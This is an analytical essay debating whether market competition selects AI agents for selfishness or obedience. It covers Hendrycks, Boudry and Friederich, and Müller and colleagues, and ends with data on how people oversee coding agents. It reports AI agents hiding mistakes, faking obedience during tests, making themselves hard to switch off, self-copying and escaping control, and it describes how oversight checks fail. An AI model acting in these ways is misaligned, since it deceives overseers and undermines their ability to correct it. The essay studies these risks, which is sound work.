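The critics agree that people won't knowingly build systems that lead to disaster. They worry that people may not notice the harm, or that safety methods will work up to some level of AI ability and then suddenly fail. In either case, the side effects would come too late to discourage buyers. The disagreement is largely about how long developers can keep finding and fixing failures by trial and error.

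### What it would cost to forgo agents

In a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimated what an advanced economy would lose by using AI only as a tool. The model runs from 2025 to 2045. In *Tool World*, AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but can't replace them. In *Agent World*, it can replace both, and agents can copy themselves as computing power becomes cheaper. Output Y depends on capital K, technology A and human labour L:

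Tool World: Y = Kᵅ(AL)¹⁻ᵅ

Agent World: Y = Kᵅ[A(L + ωN)]¹⁻ᵅ

Here α is 0.35, N is the number of agents doing production work, and ω, which varies from 1 to 10, is the number of human workers each agent equals. Agents also join the researchers whose ideas raise A. Sytsma assumes the agents are safe and aligned, and that the economy adjusts without disruption. The results come from 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities.

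| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's GDP in 2045 is 3.55 times Tool World's, but a minority of runs with explosive growth raises this average considerably. Compounding the median growth rates gives a ratio of only about 1.7. In roughly 2 per cent of runs, Tool World grows faster because the agents are inefficient or short of computing power. The gains from agents are also small where they make up less than a quarter of researchers.

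Sytsma then calculates how valuable the other benefits of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be for a planner to choose it. They would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP in total over the whole period. The lower end is about $32 trillion for the United States. The required value is lower for more risk-averse planners because they give less weight to the explosive runs. It is modest compared with the gap in 2045 because most of the gap opens late and the calculation discounts future output at 8 per cent a year. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, the required value rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP. Sytsma considers the 20-year total a low threshold if Tool World would prevent a catastrophe.

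These numbers don't show that narrow systems are worse than general ones. Tool World grows slowly because the size of the human population limits its growth in the model. Drexler's services could replace workers and automate research, so an economy built on them would resemble Agent World more than Tool World. Agent World's extra growth comes from labour that can be copied, and the equations don't require that labour to have open-ended goals.

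The model also contains one economy with no rivals, so it estimates what society would lose by giving up agents, not what a competitor would lose. A country that gave up agents on its own would bear the whole loss of growth but share any gain in safety with other countries. Sytsma estimates that making self-copying agents possible one year earlier would be worth about 60 per cent of a year's GDP, which gives developers and governments a strong reason to hurry.

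### What the agents of 2026 have settled

Long-running agents have now arrived, most clearly in programming. billshope1, in *The Battle for The Agentic Enterprise*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Radoff (2026), in *State of AI Agents and Agentic Engineering 2026*, reports that METR, which tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, put the task horizon at 14.5 hours that month.

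This progress has made one of Grace's scenarios out of date, in which demand is mostly for systems such as the GPT and DALL-E of 2022 that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. It has also weakened Drexler's argument that combining general abilities in a single agent would add complexity and require conceptual breakthroughs. One language model can now supply many services, and Drexler has since accepted that such models may make general agents easier to build than he had thought. His forecast about the order of events has held up better. In *Import AI 441*, titled "My agents are working. Are yours?", Clark (2026) credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services.

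How much agency competition favours is still disputed. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's recent restatement, describes today's "agentic" workflows as organised work on particular tasks. An open-ended objective gives a system a reason to accumulate resources that an assignment with a deadline and a budget does not. The success of an agent that repairs a program for fourteen hours and then stops is therefore strong evidence of demand for autonomy but weak evidence of demand for maximisers. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that longer tasks require more initiative from the AI, so the difference between such agents and maximisers may narrow as tasks get longer. A buyer who wants a finished program may be content with an agent that stops, but one who wants a growing share of a market has less reason to set an end point.

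## The case that competition also selects for harmful goals

Grace expects buyers to avoid AI systems whose side effects cost them too much. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour some of the traits behind those side effects, because the same traits help a system to spread. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
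2. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish.

He uses "dominant" to mean that competition may weaken safety measures until developers' intentions matter less than which designs spread. As a contrasting case, he imagines a trustworthy laboratory called OpenMind that discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it cheaply to everyone, so that its researchers' good intentions shape almost every advanced system. He thinks this is highly improbable because he expects many developers, and if some build altruistic agents, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. The argument therefore depends on many competing agents, but not on a sudden jump in ability, unlike stories in which a single AI escapes from a laboratory and takes over.

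The paper presents its conclusion as likely. In lecture slides with the same title, Hendrycks (2024) is more confident: "Some amount of misalignment is inevitable given natural selection."

Hendrycks answers the common objection that nobody knows how future AI will work by noting that people predicted eclipses without fully understanding gravity, and worked out the theory of evolution long before they knew about DNA. If we know how selection will apply to AI, he writes, "we can predict some basic traits of future AI agents". But early astronomers had long records of past eclipses, and we have no comparable record of evolving AI populations. We also can't use Darwin's theory to predict which traits will spread without describing the environment. To predict AI's traits without knowing how it works, Hendrycks has to be right about who will buy, copy and delete it.

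### Whether selection applies, and how strongly

Hendrycks thinks AI will easily meet the three conditions for natural selection. Agents will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. They will differ in fitness because some will sell better or attract more imitators. And they will retain traits from earlier models, even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse the datasets, architectures and training environments that worked last time.

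He argues that this resemblance is enough, and cites the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of any trait changes in a population. The equation splits the change from one generation to the next into two parts. The first is the tendency of individuals with more of the trait to leave more successors. The second is the average change in the trait between individuals and their successors, with more weight on individuals that leave more successors. Neither part involves genes or exact copying. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to support the idea that populations can evolve by natural selection even if their members never reproduce.

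The same equation also shows why meeting the conditions proves little about the outcome, since selection dominates only if it changes the population faster than people correct it. Suppose half of a large population of refund agents conceal their mistakes, and each leaves 10 per cent more copies than an honest agent. In the next generation, concealers make up 52.4 per cent of the population. If developers catch 5 per cent of these new concealers and retrain them to be honest, the share falls to 49.8 per cent, slightly below where it started, despite the advantage of concealment. If the rates stayed the same, concealers would settle at 45 per cent of the population. If developers caught more than about 9 per cent in each generation, concealers would eventually disappear.

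Hendrycks offers some history as evidence that competition will select for harmful goals. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and became stronger but harder to understand. Large language models then picked up abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted, including some dangerous ones. At each stage, the approach that performed better gave people less insight into the system. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will tolerate selfishness, because AlphaZero's opacity didn't make it do anything to spread itself.

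### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks's second premise comes from biology. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother readier to mate again. A gene that made lions care for all cubs equally would spread less than one that made them kill other males' cubs. Hendrycks uses "selfish", without moral judgement, to describe behaviour that helps to spread an individual's own information, often at the expense of others. A lion can be selfish in this sense without knowing anything about genes, and an AI system can be selfish without any conscious intent.

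The definition is broad. Hendrycks writes that an AI is often behaving selfishly when it automates a task and leaves a person jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. This includes AIs that help people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret. The hands-off retailer's refund agent could count as selfish once it replaces the employee who used to approve refunds, even if the manager and the customers are delighted with it.

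If selfishness only means this, the conclusion follows almost directly from the prevalence claim, but we learn little from it about the agents' goals. Hendrycks also draws a stronger conclusion, that the most influential agents will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". For that to follow, selection would have to favour systems that work against people, not just systems that replace workers.

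### Why cooperation might leave people out

Natural selection also produces animals that help others. Vampire bats feed members of their group that have failed to find blood, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving the colony. Hendrycks goes through the usual explanations of such behaviour and argues that the mechanisms they describe would mostly lead AIs to help one another.

One explanation for cooperation is reciprocity, in which an animal helps others that are likely to help it in return. This works only while both sides have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and Hendrycks expects AIs far more capable than us to gain just as little from our help. Another explanation is kinship. Selection can favour helping a relative if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. (Hendrycks states this inequality the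 wrong way round, but correcting it doesn't change his conclusion.) AIs would be much more closely related to each other than to humans, so kinship would encourage them to favour their own kind. A third explanation is that groups of cooperators can outcompete other groups. But Hendrycks compares a group of very capable AIs and humans to a jury of adults and toddlers, and the AIs might do better without the humans.

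He also considers whether more intelligent AIs would become more moral. That would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs choose to act on them. He thinks relying on all three would be foolish.

Most of these arguments are about AIs that no longer need people. People currently supply the chips, electricity and money, so an AI system spreads mainly by being useful to them. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity might make sense for AIs about as capable as humans. His case is much stronger for a later period, but it leaves open what sort of AIs would enter that period after years of selection by human customers. Boudry and Friederich base their domestication objection on human control over which systems get copied.

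### Traits that could help a system spread

Hendrycks suggests that some traits could evolve repeatedly in AI, as eyes have in animals. One is being useful, but *appearing* useful also wins customers. People reward an AI for answers they think are right, so when people are mistaken, they may teach it to tell them what they want to hear.

Suppose two refund agents each make 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases. A reviewer notices 16 of the first agent's mistakes but only 2 of the second's, because the second writes more persuasive explanations. The second appears eight times more reliable, so the manager keeps it and deletes the first. Nobody wanted a deceptive agent, and the agent needn't have intended to deceive anyone. Harris (2026) finds in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that the risk is lower if reproduction depends on objective criteria instead of human judgement.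 A program that checks mathematical proofs, for example, isn't swayed by a persuasive explanation, but there is no such test for many of the things businesses want from AI.

Being hard to switch off could also help an AI survive competition. Hendrycks argues that a company trying to cut costs is more likely to drop an AI that is simple to deactivate than one that has become part of its daily operations. An AI might become hard to remove by making people dependent on it, or by arguing that an easily accessible off-switch makes it less reliable.

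One of Hendrycks's own examples shows the limits of this advantage. Microsoft stopped users from removing its browser, Internet Explorer, and some websites worked only with it. People still abandoned it once it became slow and insecure, and Microsoft's next browser used the same underlying technology as its rival, Chrome. The advantage also depends on whether selection acts on individual copies or on designs. A model that lets its operator replace it easily may lose many copies and still have more successors, because each replacement is a newer version of the same product.

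The last trait on Hendrycks's list is power-seeking. An agent with more money and influence can do more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep it and buy others like it. The agent could also use its influence to pressure people into adopting it. But acquiring resources has costs, and Drexler expects developers to remove any activity that doesn't contribute to the task. Power-seeking is therefore most likely to spread where it is profitable for the owner, or where the owner can't see what it costs.

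### "Don't break the law" and "don't get caught"

Hendrycks expects companies to give their agents *side constraints*, which are rules that an agent must follow while it pursues its goal. A responsible company might tell its agent "don't break the law", while a less responsible one might say "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has all the first agent's options, plus some illegal ones. It may rarely use them, but it will do better whenever a crime would be profitable and nobody would notice.

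Suppose the law requires retailers to pay refunds within 14 days, and a retailer could make an extra $20,000 a month by paying late. The regulator has a 10 per cent chance each month of noticing, and the fine is $100,000. The expected fine is $10,000, so an agent that weighs fines against profits will pay late and gain $10,000 a month on average. A competitor whose agent obeys the law forgoes that money. If the chance of detection rises to 30 per cent, the expected fine becomes $30,000, and both agents should pay on time. The agent that weighs fines against profits then has no advantage, and it will do worse if it underestimates the chance of detection and pays late.

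The extra options help only an agent that uses them well, as with Gwern's proof about agents and tools. The benefit of a weak constraint also depends on how well the authorities enforce the law.

The late-paying agent is doing what its operator asked, so it is misaligned with society but not with the retailer. Hendrycks also predicts that successful agents will manipulate their own overseers. An agent that has learned to hide things from a regulator may well be able to hide them from a manager. But the retailer profits when the agent deceives regulators and loses when it deceives managers, so it has a reason to select for the first and against the second. Hendrycks's prediction requires either that agents that deceive regulators also tend to deceive their managers, or that managers can't detect the deception.

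### How less oversight could lead to still less

In Hendrycks's account, autonomy and selection reinforce each other. People check an AI's work carefully at first, but after months without finding anything to correct, they drop the checks to save time. They then give the AI vaguer tasks. A company whose AI has written successful advertisements from detailed instructions for a year might simply ask it for a new campaign. The company may let the AI spend money, direct other AI systems, and hire or fire staff so that it can carry out such open-ended tasks.

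With fewer people watching, an agent that deceives or seeks power is less likely to be replaced, so these traits can spread. Such agents will persuade their overseers to delegate even more. Eventually AIs develop the next generation of AIs, and the original designers' intentions have little effect on the result.

The first step repeats the bottleneck argument and adds the danger that agents that hide their mistakes have the cleanest records. A clean record is a good reason to drop a check only if the check would have revealed the mistakes. However, the process could stop or reverse at several points. A fraud or an expensive failure might lead firms to restore the checks they had dropped. Hendrycks himself acknowledges that global coordination could prevent the competitive struggle on which selection depends.

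He also argues that the later stages could happen very quickly, because AIs might modify themselves thousands of times an hour. But selection can't work faster than success becomes apparent. If a refund agent rewrites itself a thousand times in a morning and the retailer compares profits once a month, market competition can't select between most of those versions. Very fast evolution would require either an immediate measure of success, such as a score on an automated test, or systems that copy themselves without waiting for a customer.

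### Evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry concentrate on systems of this kind in *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in April 2026. Szathmáry and Müller are evolutionary biologists, and Steels is an AI researcher. In the abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, they define evolvable AI as systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". An agent would qualify if it produced altered copies of itself and the changes made some copies spread more than others, but a chatbot that never changes doesn't qualify, however capable it is.

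Such systems could evolve much faster than animals because they can pass on what they have learned, whereas a giraffe that stretches its neck doesn't pass the longer neck on to its calves. They can also design improvements rather than wait for useful mutations.

Such evolution is a breeder scenario if humans control it and an ecosystem scenario if they don't, but which applies can be hard to decide. One of the paper's borderline examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version and tests the result on programming problems. Müller and his co-authors think it is "edging closer" to an ecosystem, but Boudry classes it as breeding because people chose the tests. A clearer example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody programmed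 them to exploit one another, but parasites evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites.

Many commercial systems would be hard to classify. If the hands-off retailer automatically copied whichever agent made the most money, a human would have chosen the criterion, but nobody would be looking at which traits it favoured. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can apply it.

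Müller and his co-authors think that even breeding could go wrong. Farmers have mostly selected animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which don't affect how easily farmers can control them. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people can control animals largely because of their own greater cognitive ability. There may also be many breeders with different aims. A developer might select for docility, but platforms that use its model could then select for versions that hold users' attention or evade filters.

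Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry*, citing Hendrycks, that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures in testing. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in every 100,000 tasks. A trial of 10,000 tasks would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem, yet a million tasks in ordinary use would produce about ten disasters.

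In an ecosystem of self-copying AIs, attempts to regain control could make the problem worse. An antibiotic that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, a program that deletes most of the AIs would leave those best at avoiding deletion. The paper concludes that human control over AI reproduction has to be complete.

They also think that AI could cause serious harm well before it reaches human-level intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the paper from their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. An efficient self-copying AI wouldn't need to outwit anyone to be dangerous, because it would use computers and electricity that people depend on, leaving less for them as it spread. The researchers therefore consider the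 point at which AI can evolve towards greater complexity potentially more important than the point at which it matches humans.

The rabies example shows that a simple organism can manipulate a much cleverer one, but it does not show how soon AI could do the same. The virus evolved over a vast number of generations in animals. AI systems might need far fewer, since they would start with skills such as writing code and persuading people. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions and by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve, but warn that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

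## The case that buyers will select for obedient agents

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet the three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction), but they deny that this tells us which traits will spread. Wolves and dogs have common ancestors and both meet these conditions, but people decided which dogs bred, and they mostly wanted obedient ones. If developers and buyers decide which AI systems get copied, even a fiercely competitive market might favour obedience.

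### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich borrow an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who proposed in 2009 that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. He compares populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately their members copy themselves, whether small changes in design make small differences to success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Most wild animals are close to the central, or "paradigmatic", case. Empires are a marginal case because, as Boudry and Friederich point out, successful ones conquer their neighbours but don't produce offspring.

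AI development differs from the central case in several ways:

| | Paradigmatic evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often deliberate changes, including redesigns from scratch |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rivals' products |
| Selection | Nobody chooses who reproduces | Developers, buyers and regulators choose, with purposes in mind |

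Boudry and Friederich argue that borrowing from rivals weakens natural selection because it mixes lines of descent. A developer can copy a competitor's useful technique without copying the rest of the product. But borrowing can also spread harmful traits faster, as when bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to one another.

They give the last row the most weight. Even if every new variant were random, a breeder who chose among them would still get more of the desired traits.

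### Dogs and their breeders

The usual test of domestication is whether humans control reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so by this test they are only partly domesticated. Biologists still dispute the definition. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, largely accept a critic's point that their own definition does not distinguish domesticated species from those that merely live alongside people. For AI, control of reproduction is the useful test, because whoever controls copying can stop it.

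Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience. A dog that attacks people is likely to be killed or kept from breeding, so aggression reduces its fitness. Boudry and Friederich think AI is in much the same position. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5. It did not arise from GPT-4 making altered copies of itself and competing in the wild. Developers will probably also remove systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking, which puts such systems at a disadvantage.

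People who choose which agents to copy don't necessarily control which traits spread. Darwin described "unconscious selection", a category between deliberate breeding and natural selection, in which people favour certain animals without intending to change the breed. Similarly, the manager who keeps and copies a refund agent because its persuasive explanations hide its mistakes is selecting for agents that hide mistakes, without knowing or wanting to.

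Domestication also does not make a system safe. People bred some dogs to fight, and an American Bully XL can endanger its own owner. If an army selected AI systems for how efficiently they killed, Boudry and Friederich would call those systems domesticated too, since people would control their reproduction. The domestication argument therefore offers some reassurance about agents disobeying their operators, but much less about operators using agents to harm people.

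### Two senses of "natural selection"

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He argues that AI will undergo natural selection because it meets Lewontin's conditions, which dog breeding also satisfies, but his evidence that natural selection produces selfishness comes from lions, cuckoos and parasites, which nobody bred. His conclusion that AI will be selfish would follow only if AI evolved as lions did, without anyone choosing which individuals reproduce.

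Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection in an appendix. He argues that rivals often force people into choices that appear free, so "most artificial selection choices are a function of competition". He sees little point in calling selection artificial when a firm picks the most competitive agent to avoid bankruptcy. He adds that it may be too late to choose once people depend on an agent.

This is a substantive answer, but it doesn't complete Hendrycks's argument. A sheep farmer under severe pressure from falling wool prices still needs a dog that comes when called. Competition limits the farmer's choices without making disobedience profitable. Hendrycks has to show that selfish AI agents would do better at the jobs people give them, or that buyers couldn't recognise selfishness. Examples from the wild don't show either. Boudry and Friederich's argument, in turn, requires that obedient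 agents not be much slower or less capable than others. If they were, competition might push firms to stop choosing them.

### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution) that Hendrycks reached an extreme conclusion without a formal model, though economics and evolutionary biology have plenty of suitable ones. Cowen wanted any such model to include two things.

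Cowen argued that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. He cited users who preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some buyers may want ruthless agents, but Cowen doesn't look for ruthlessness in research assistants and doubts that most employers do. How much ruthlessness people want will depend on the job, and he thought this was the main question for Hendrycks to address.

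The other was that people can use *principal-agent contracts*, which tie payment to results when the person paying can't observe effort. Suppose a refund agent gives up 10 units of whatever it values by working carefully, and this raises the chance of a good month from 50 to 90 per cent. A bonus of more than 25 units for a good month would make care worthwhile, because adding 40 percentage points to the chance of getting it would be worth more than 10 units. This assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average payment. Cowen notes that risk-averse agents would shirk more, but could still do a fair amount of work.

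The contract works only if the owner can recognise a good month. If the agent can fake a good month 90 per cent of the time without doing careful work, no bonus will make it careful. The owner must also have something to offer that the agent values and can't take for itself. Cowen limited both of his points to an early period, so they don't rule out Hendrycks's story about AIs that no longer need people. But Hendrycks still has to explain how selfish agents would become common while people were still choosing among them.

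Boudry and Friederich also argue without a model, so the request for one applies to them too. Lo and Zhao have since responded to that request with their own model.

### Aircraft, reactors and AI

Hendrycks could reply that even well-meaning buyers may get a dangerous technology if competition makes every developer cut corners. Boudry and Friederich answer that air travel and nuclear power both became safer under competition. Airlines publish their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly because frightened passengers go elsewhere. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, even counting its accidents and waste, although early critics had predicted that a race to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

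Boudry and Friederich don't claim that competition selects for safety by itself. It also takes strict regulation, legal liability and customers who want safety. Airline passengers have an especially strong reason to want it, because they are on board when a plane fails. But a retailer that buys an agent to handle refunds isn't among the people the agent cheats. Nuclear power is a closer comparison for such harm to third parties, and much of the pressure to make it safe came from regulators. But Boudry and Friederich also mention analysts who think the rules became excessive and held the industry back. A government that feared losing an AI race might be less willing to accept rules that slowed its AI industry.

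Boudry and Friederich discuss two differences that could make AI harder to regulate than nuclear technology. The first is its breadth of use. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant, and trace what would follow. Inspectors trying to limit the spread of nuclear weapons can concentrate on a few steps, such as uranium enrichment. But general AI could cause harm through bioweapons, concentrated political power, theft of computing resources or something nobody has thought of yet. They concede that this may make AI hard to regulate but see no reason why it would favour selfishness. More uses would also bring more tests and more kinds of buyers, each selecting for something different.

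That answer holds for traits that only some buyers want, but certain traits may help in nearly every job. Dog breeders wanted very different animals, yet most of them wanted tameness. Most AI buyers will likewise want an agent that follows their instructions, and they will tend to keep one that *appears* to succeed. Both pressures remain even when buyers want agents for different jobs.

The second difference is *opacity*. Engineers understand why an aircraft flies much better than they understand why a large neural network gives a particular answer. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked in ignorance for thousands of years. Those breeders were still choosing, though crudely, by outward results. They knew nothing of DNA, and their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. Plant breeders today still bombard seeds with radiation and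 keep the mutants they like.

The comparison works as long as the outward results fairly represent how the organism behaves. A poisonous potato stays poisonous when someone tests it, but an AI agent that recognises a test might behave differently during it. Hendrycks makes a similar contrast with nuclear accidents, writing that radiation may spread but isn't trying to.

### An agent that fakes obedience

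Boudry and Friederich expect developers to build agents with *situational awareness*, which is knowledge of what they are, how they were trained and how they affect the world. Such an agent might work out what its selectors want and, if it were already selfish, behave well until it was safe to stop. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent with this awareness would probably try to subvert its domestication.

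They reply that the objection is close to circular. Hendrycks set out to explain how AI would become selfish, but an agent that hides its selfishness from breeders must already be selfish. For natural selection to produce this selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers ever responding effectively. They know of no good reason to expect that.

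The reply rebuts the claim that selection alone creates selfish motives. It doesn't show that buyers could remove such motives if they arose another way, and training might produce them. If training rewards an agent for low refund costs, the agent might learn to pursue low costs for their own sake. If it also understood that the manager would replace it for cheating customers, it would have a reason to cheat only when unobserved. It wouldn't need a prior wish to survive or reproduce, because being replaced would prevent it from cutting costs. This is a form of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that many goals give a system a reason to keep running and gain resources. Boudry and Friederich deliberately exclude it from their paper, and Boudry elsewhere calls it weak and speculative.

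Suppose a developer screens 1,000 candidate agents, of which 890 are obedient, 100 openly disobey and 10 fake obedience. The test removes 95 of the openly disobedient agents and none of the fakers. This reduces the number of disobedient agents from 110 to 15, but 10 of those 15 are fakers, which the test can't detect. The fakers' share of all agents barely changes, rising from 1 to 1.1 per cent.

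This supports Boudry and Friederich in one respect, since the test hardly makes fakers more common. Fakers would need some further advantage to take over. If each faker left 10 per cent more copies than other agents, fakers would make up half the population after about 47 generations. Developers who release a new model every few months would have years to notice, but a firm that automatically copied its best-performing agents every night would have less than two months.

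Boudry has since argued that current models don't really deceive anyone. They learned from human writing, so they produce deceitful text where a story would call for it, just as they declare their love in a romance. *What Does AI Want?* adds that biological deception serves something with a stake in the outcome, such as a gene that spreads because a predator mistakes a moth for something else. Boudry thinks a deployed language model has no such stake, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

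But it can depend on that. The manager who deletes the more honest refund agent and copies the more persuasive one creates such a feedback loop, whether or not either agent wants anything. Training can do the same if it rewards answers that mislead the people grading them. A model that hides mistakes because it imitates a dishonest clerk does as much damage as one with motives of its own. Boudry grants that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

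Boudry's better evidence is that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively and that models have improved on alignment tests, as we would expect if people were domesticating AI. But a model that had learned to fake obedience would also do well on those tests. The better scores therefore show that people are selecting for good behaviour during tests, but not how much of that behaviour carries over to ordinary use.

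### The 2026 exchange

The dispute then moved to PNAS, where Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had published *Evolvable AI*. Boudry replied in an essay, which Quillette also published in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and then condensed it into a commentary for PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. Both sides think evolution outside human control would be dangerous.

One objection is that AI has many breeders with different aims. Boudry answered that dogs and medieval crops did too, since thousands of people bred them without a central plan.

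Boudry replied to the warning that selecting for intelligence could weaken human control by pointing out that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster and no harder to control. This shows that a system can become more capable without becoming less obedient. But a good business agent, unlike a chess program, has to understand people and act in the world, so its useful skills overlap much more with the skills it would need to evade control.

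In their reply, published on 2 July, Müller and colleagues argued that deception would matter whether it came from evolution or training, because it could give AI leverage over people. An AI could use that leverage to become able to copy itself with heritable changes, and uncontrolled evolution could then begin. This avoids the charge of circularity, since selection no longer has to produce the first deceptive agent. They also invoked the precautionary principle, arguing that society should act before the danger is certain. Boudry objected that precaution can also do harm, as when countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over a risk of blood clots that was smaller than the risk from COVID. Even so, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

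The remaining dispute is over when people would lose control of AI reproduction. Müller and colleagues think it could be soon, because AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments. Boudry thinks their warning overstates how close we are, because people still decide which systems developers keep and release. These claims are compatible, because an agent that can copy itself has one of the abilities it would need to escape, but evolution requires its copies to persist, vary and spread at different rates without anyone being able to stop them.

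Rana and Singh, whose letter PNAS published on 10 July, suggest five things to check:

- whether a system can create new copies or instances on its own
- whether its instructions, memories or code persist in later versions
- whether it can alter them
- whether some versions gain from rewards, sales or evasion
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers or other outside resources.

An automated retailer could meet all five criteria on the list while its manager still had the power to switch everything off. The list therefore measures how readily a system could evolve, but not whether people could control it. Rana and Singh's proposed release conditions come closer to testing for control. They would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves unsupervised, and would require every variant to carry a signature that people could revoke.

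AI systems bred for obedience might still escape human control. The biological review *Getting Back to Nature* notes that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in the wild, yet animals and plants have gone feral many times. Boudry thinks some AI systems probably will too, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose, but he expects defenders to contain them with the help of obedient AI. Security firms have fought computer viruses for decades without a catastrophe. That record is only partly reassuring, because Boudry and Friederich themselves classify most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution. Most viruses don't mutate and stay the same until a person rewrites them.

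## Whether companies and armed forces are removing humans from decisions

Gwern expects organisations to drop human approvals as they become bottlenecks, while Boudry and Friederich expect people to continue choosing which AI systems to keep. Both predictions are about behaviour that outsiders can observe. By late 2026, companies had been running capable coding agents for about a year, and the Pentagon had requested tens of billions of dollars for autonomous warfare.

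Rising use of agents isn't enough to confirm the prevalence claim, because organisations might adopt agents to meet investors' expectations or because managers are curious. Selection also requires that adopters gain on rivals that keep people in charge, or at least that those rivals copy them for fear of falling behind. Suppose a retailer grows by 20 per cent in the year after it stops requiring human approval for its agents' decisions. It may already have been growing that fast, which gave it the money to experiment. A fair test would compare it with a retailer of similar size and earlier growth that uses AI as a tool but still requires human approval. If the second retailer didn't use AI, the comparison couldn't separate the effect of removing human approval from the effect of using AI at all.

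### How much people still check

The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, a programming agent that Anthropic sells. Until August 2026 it asked its user's permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted, and this hardly changed over several months. The longest one in a thousand runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. Because the growth was smooth even when new models came out, Anthropic infers that the models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

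Users give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Instead of approving actions beforehand, they seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong.

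The human approvals that remain may provide little protection. Users accept 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. To test whether people were reading them, the company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

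An automated check that reviews each action blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught 6 that it missed, so adding a human reviewer to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

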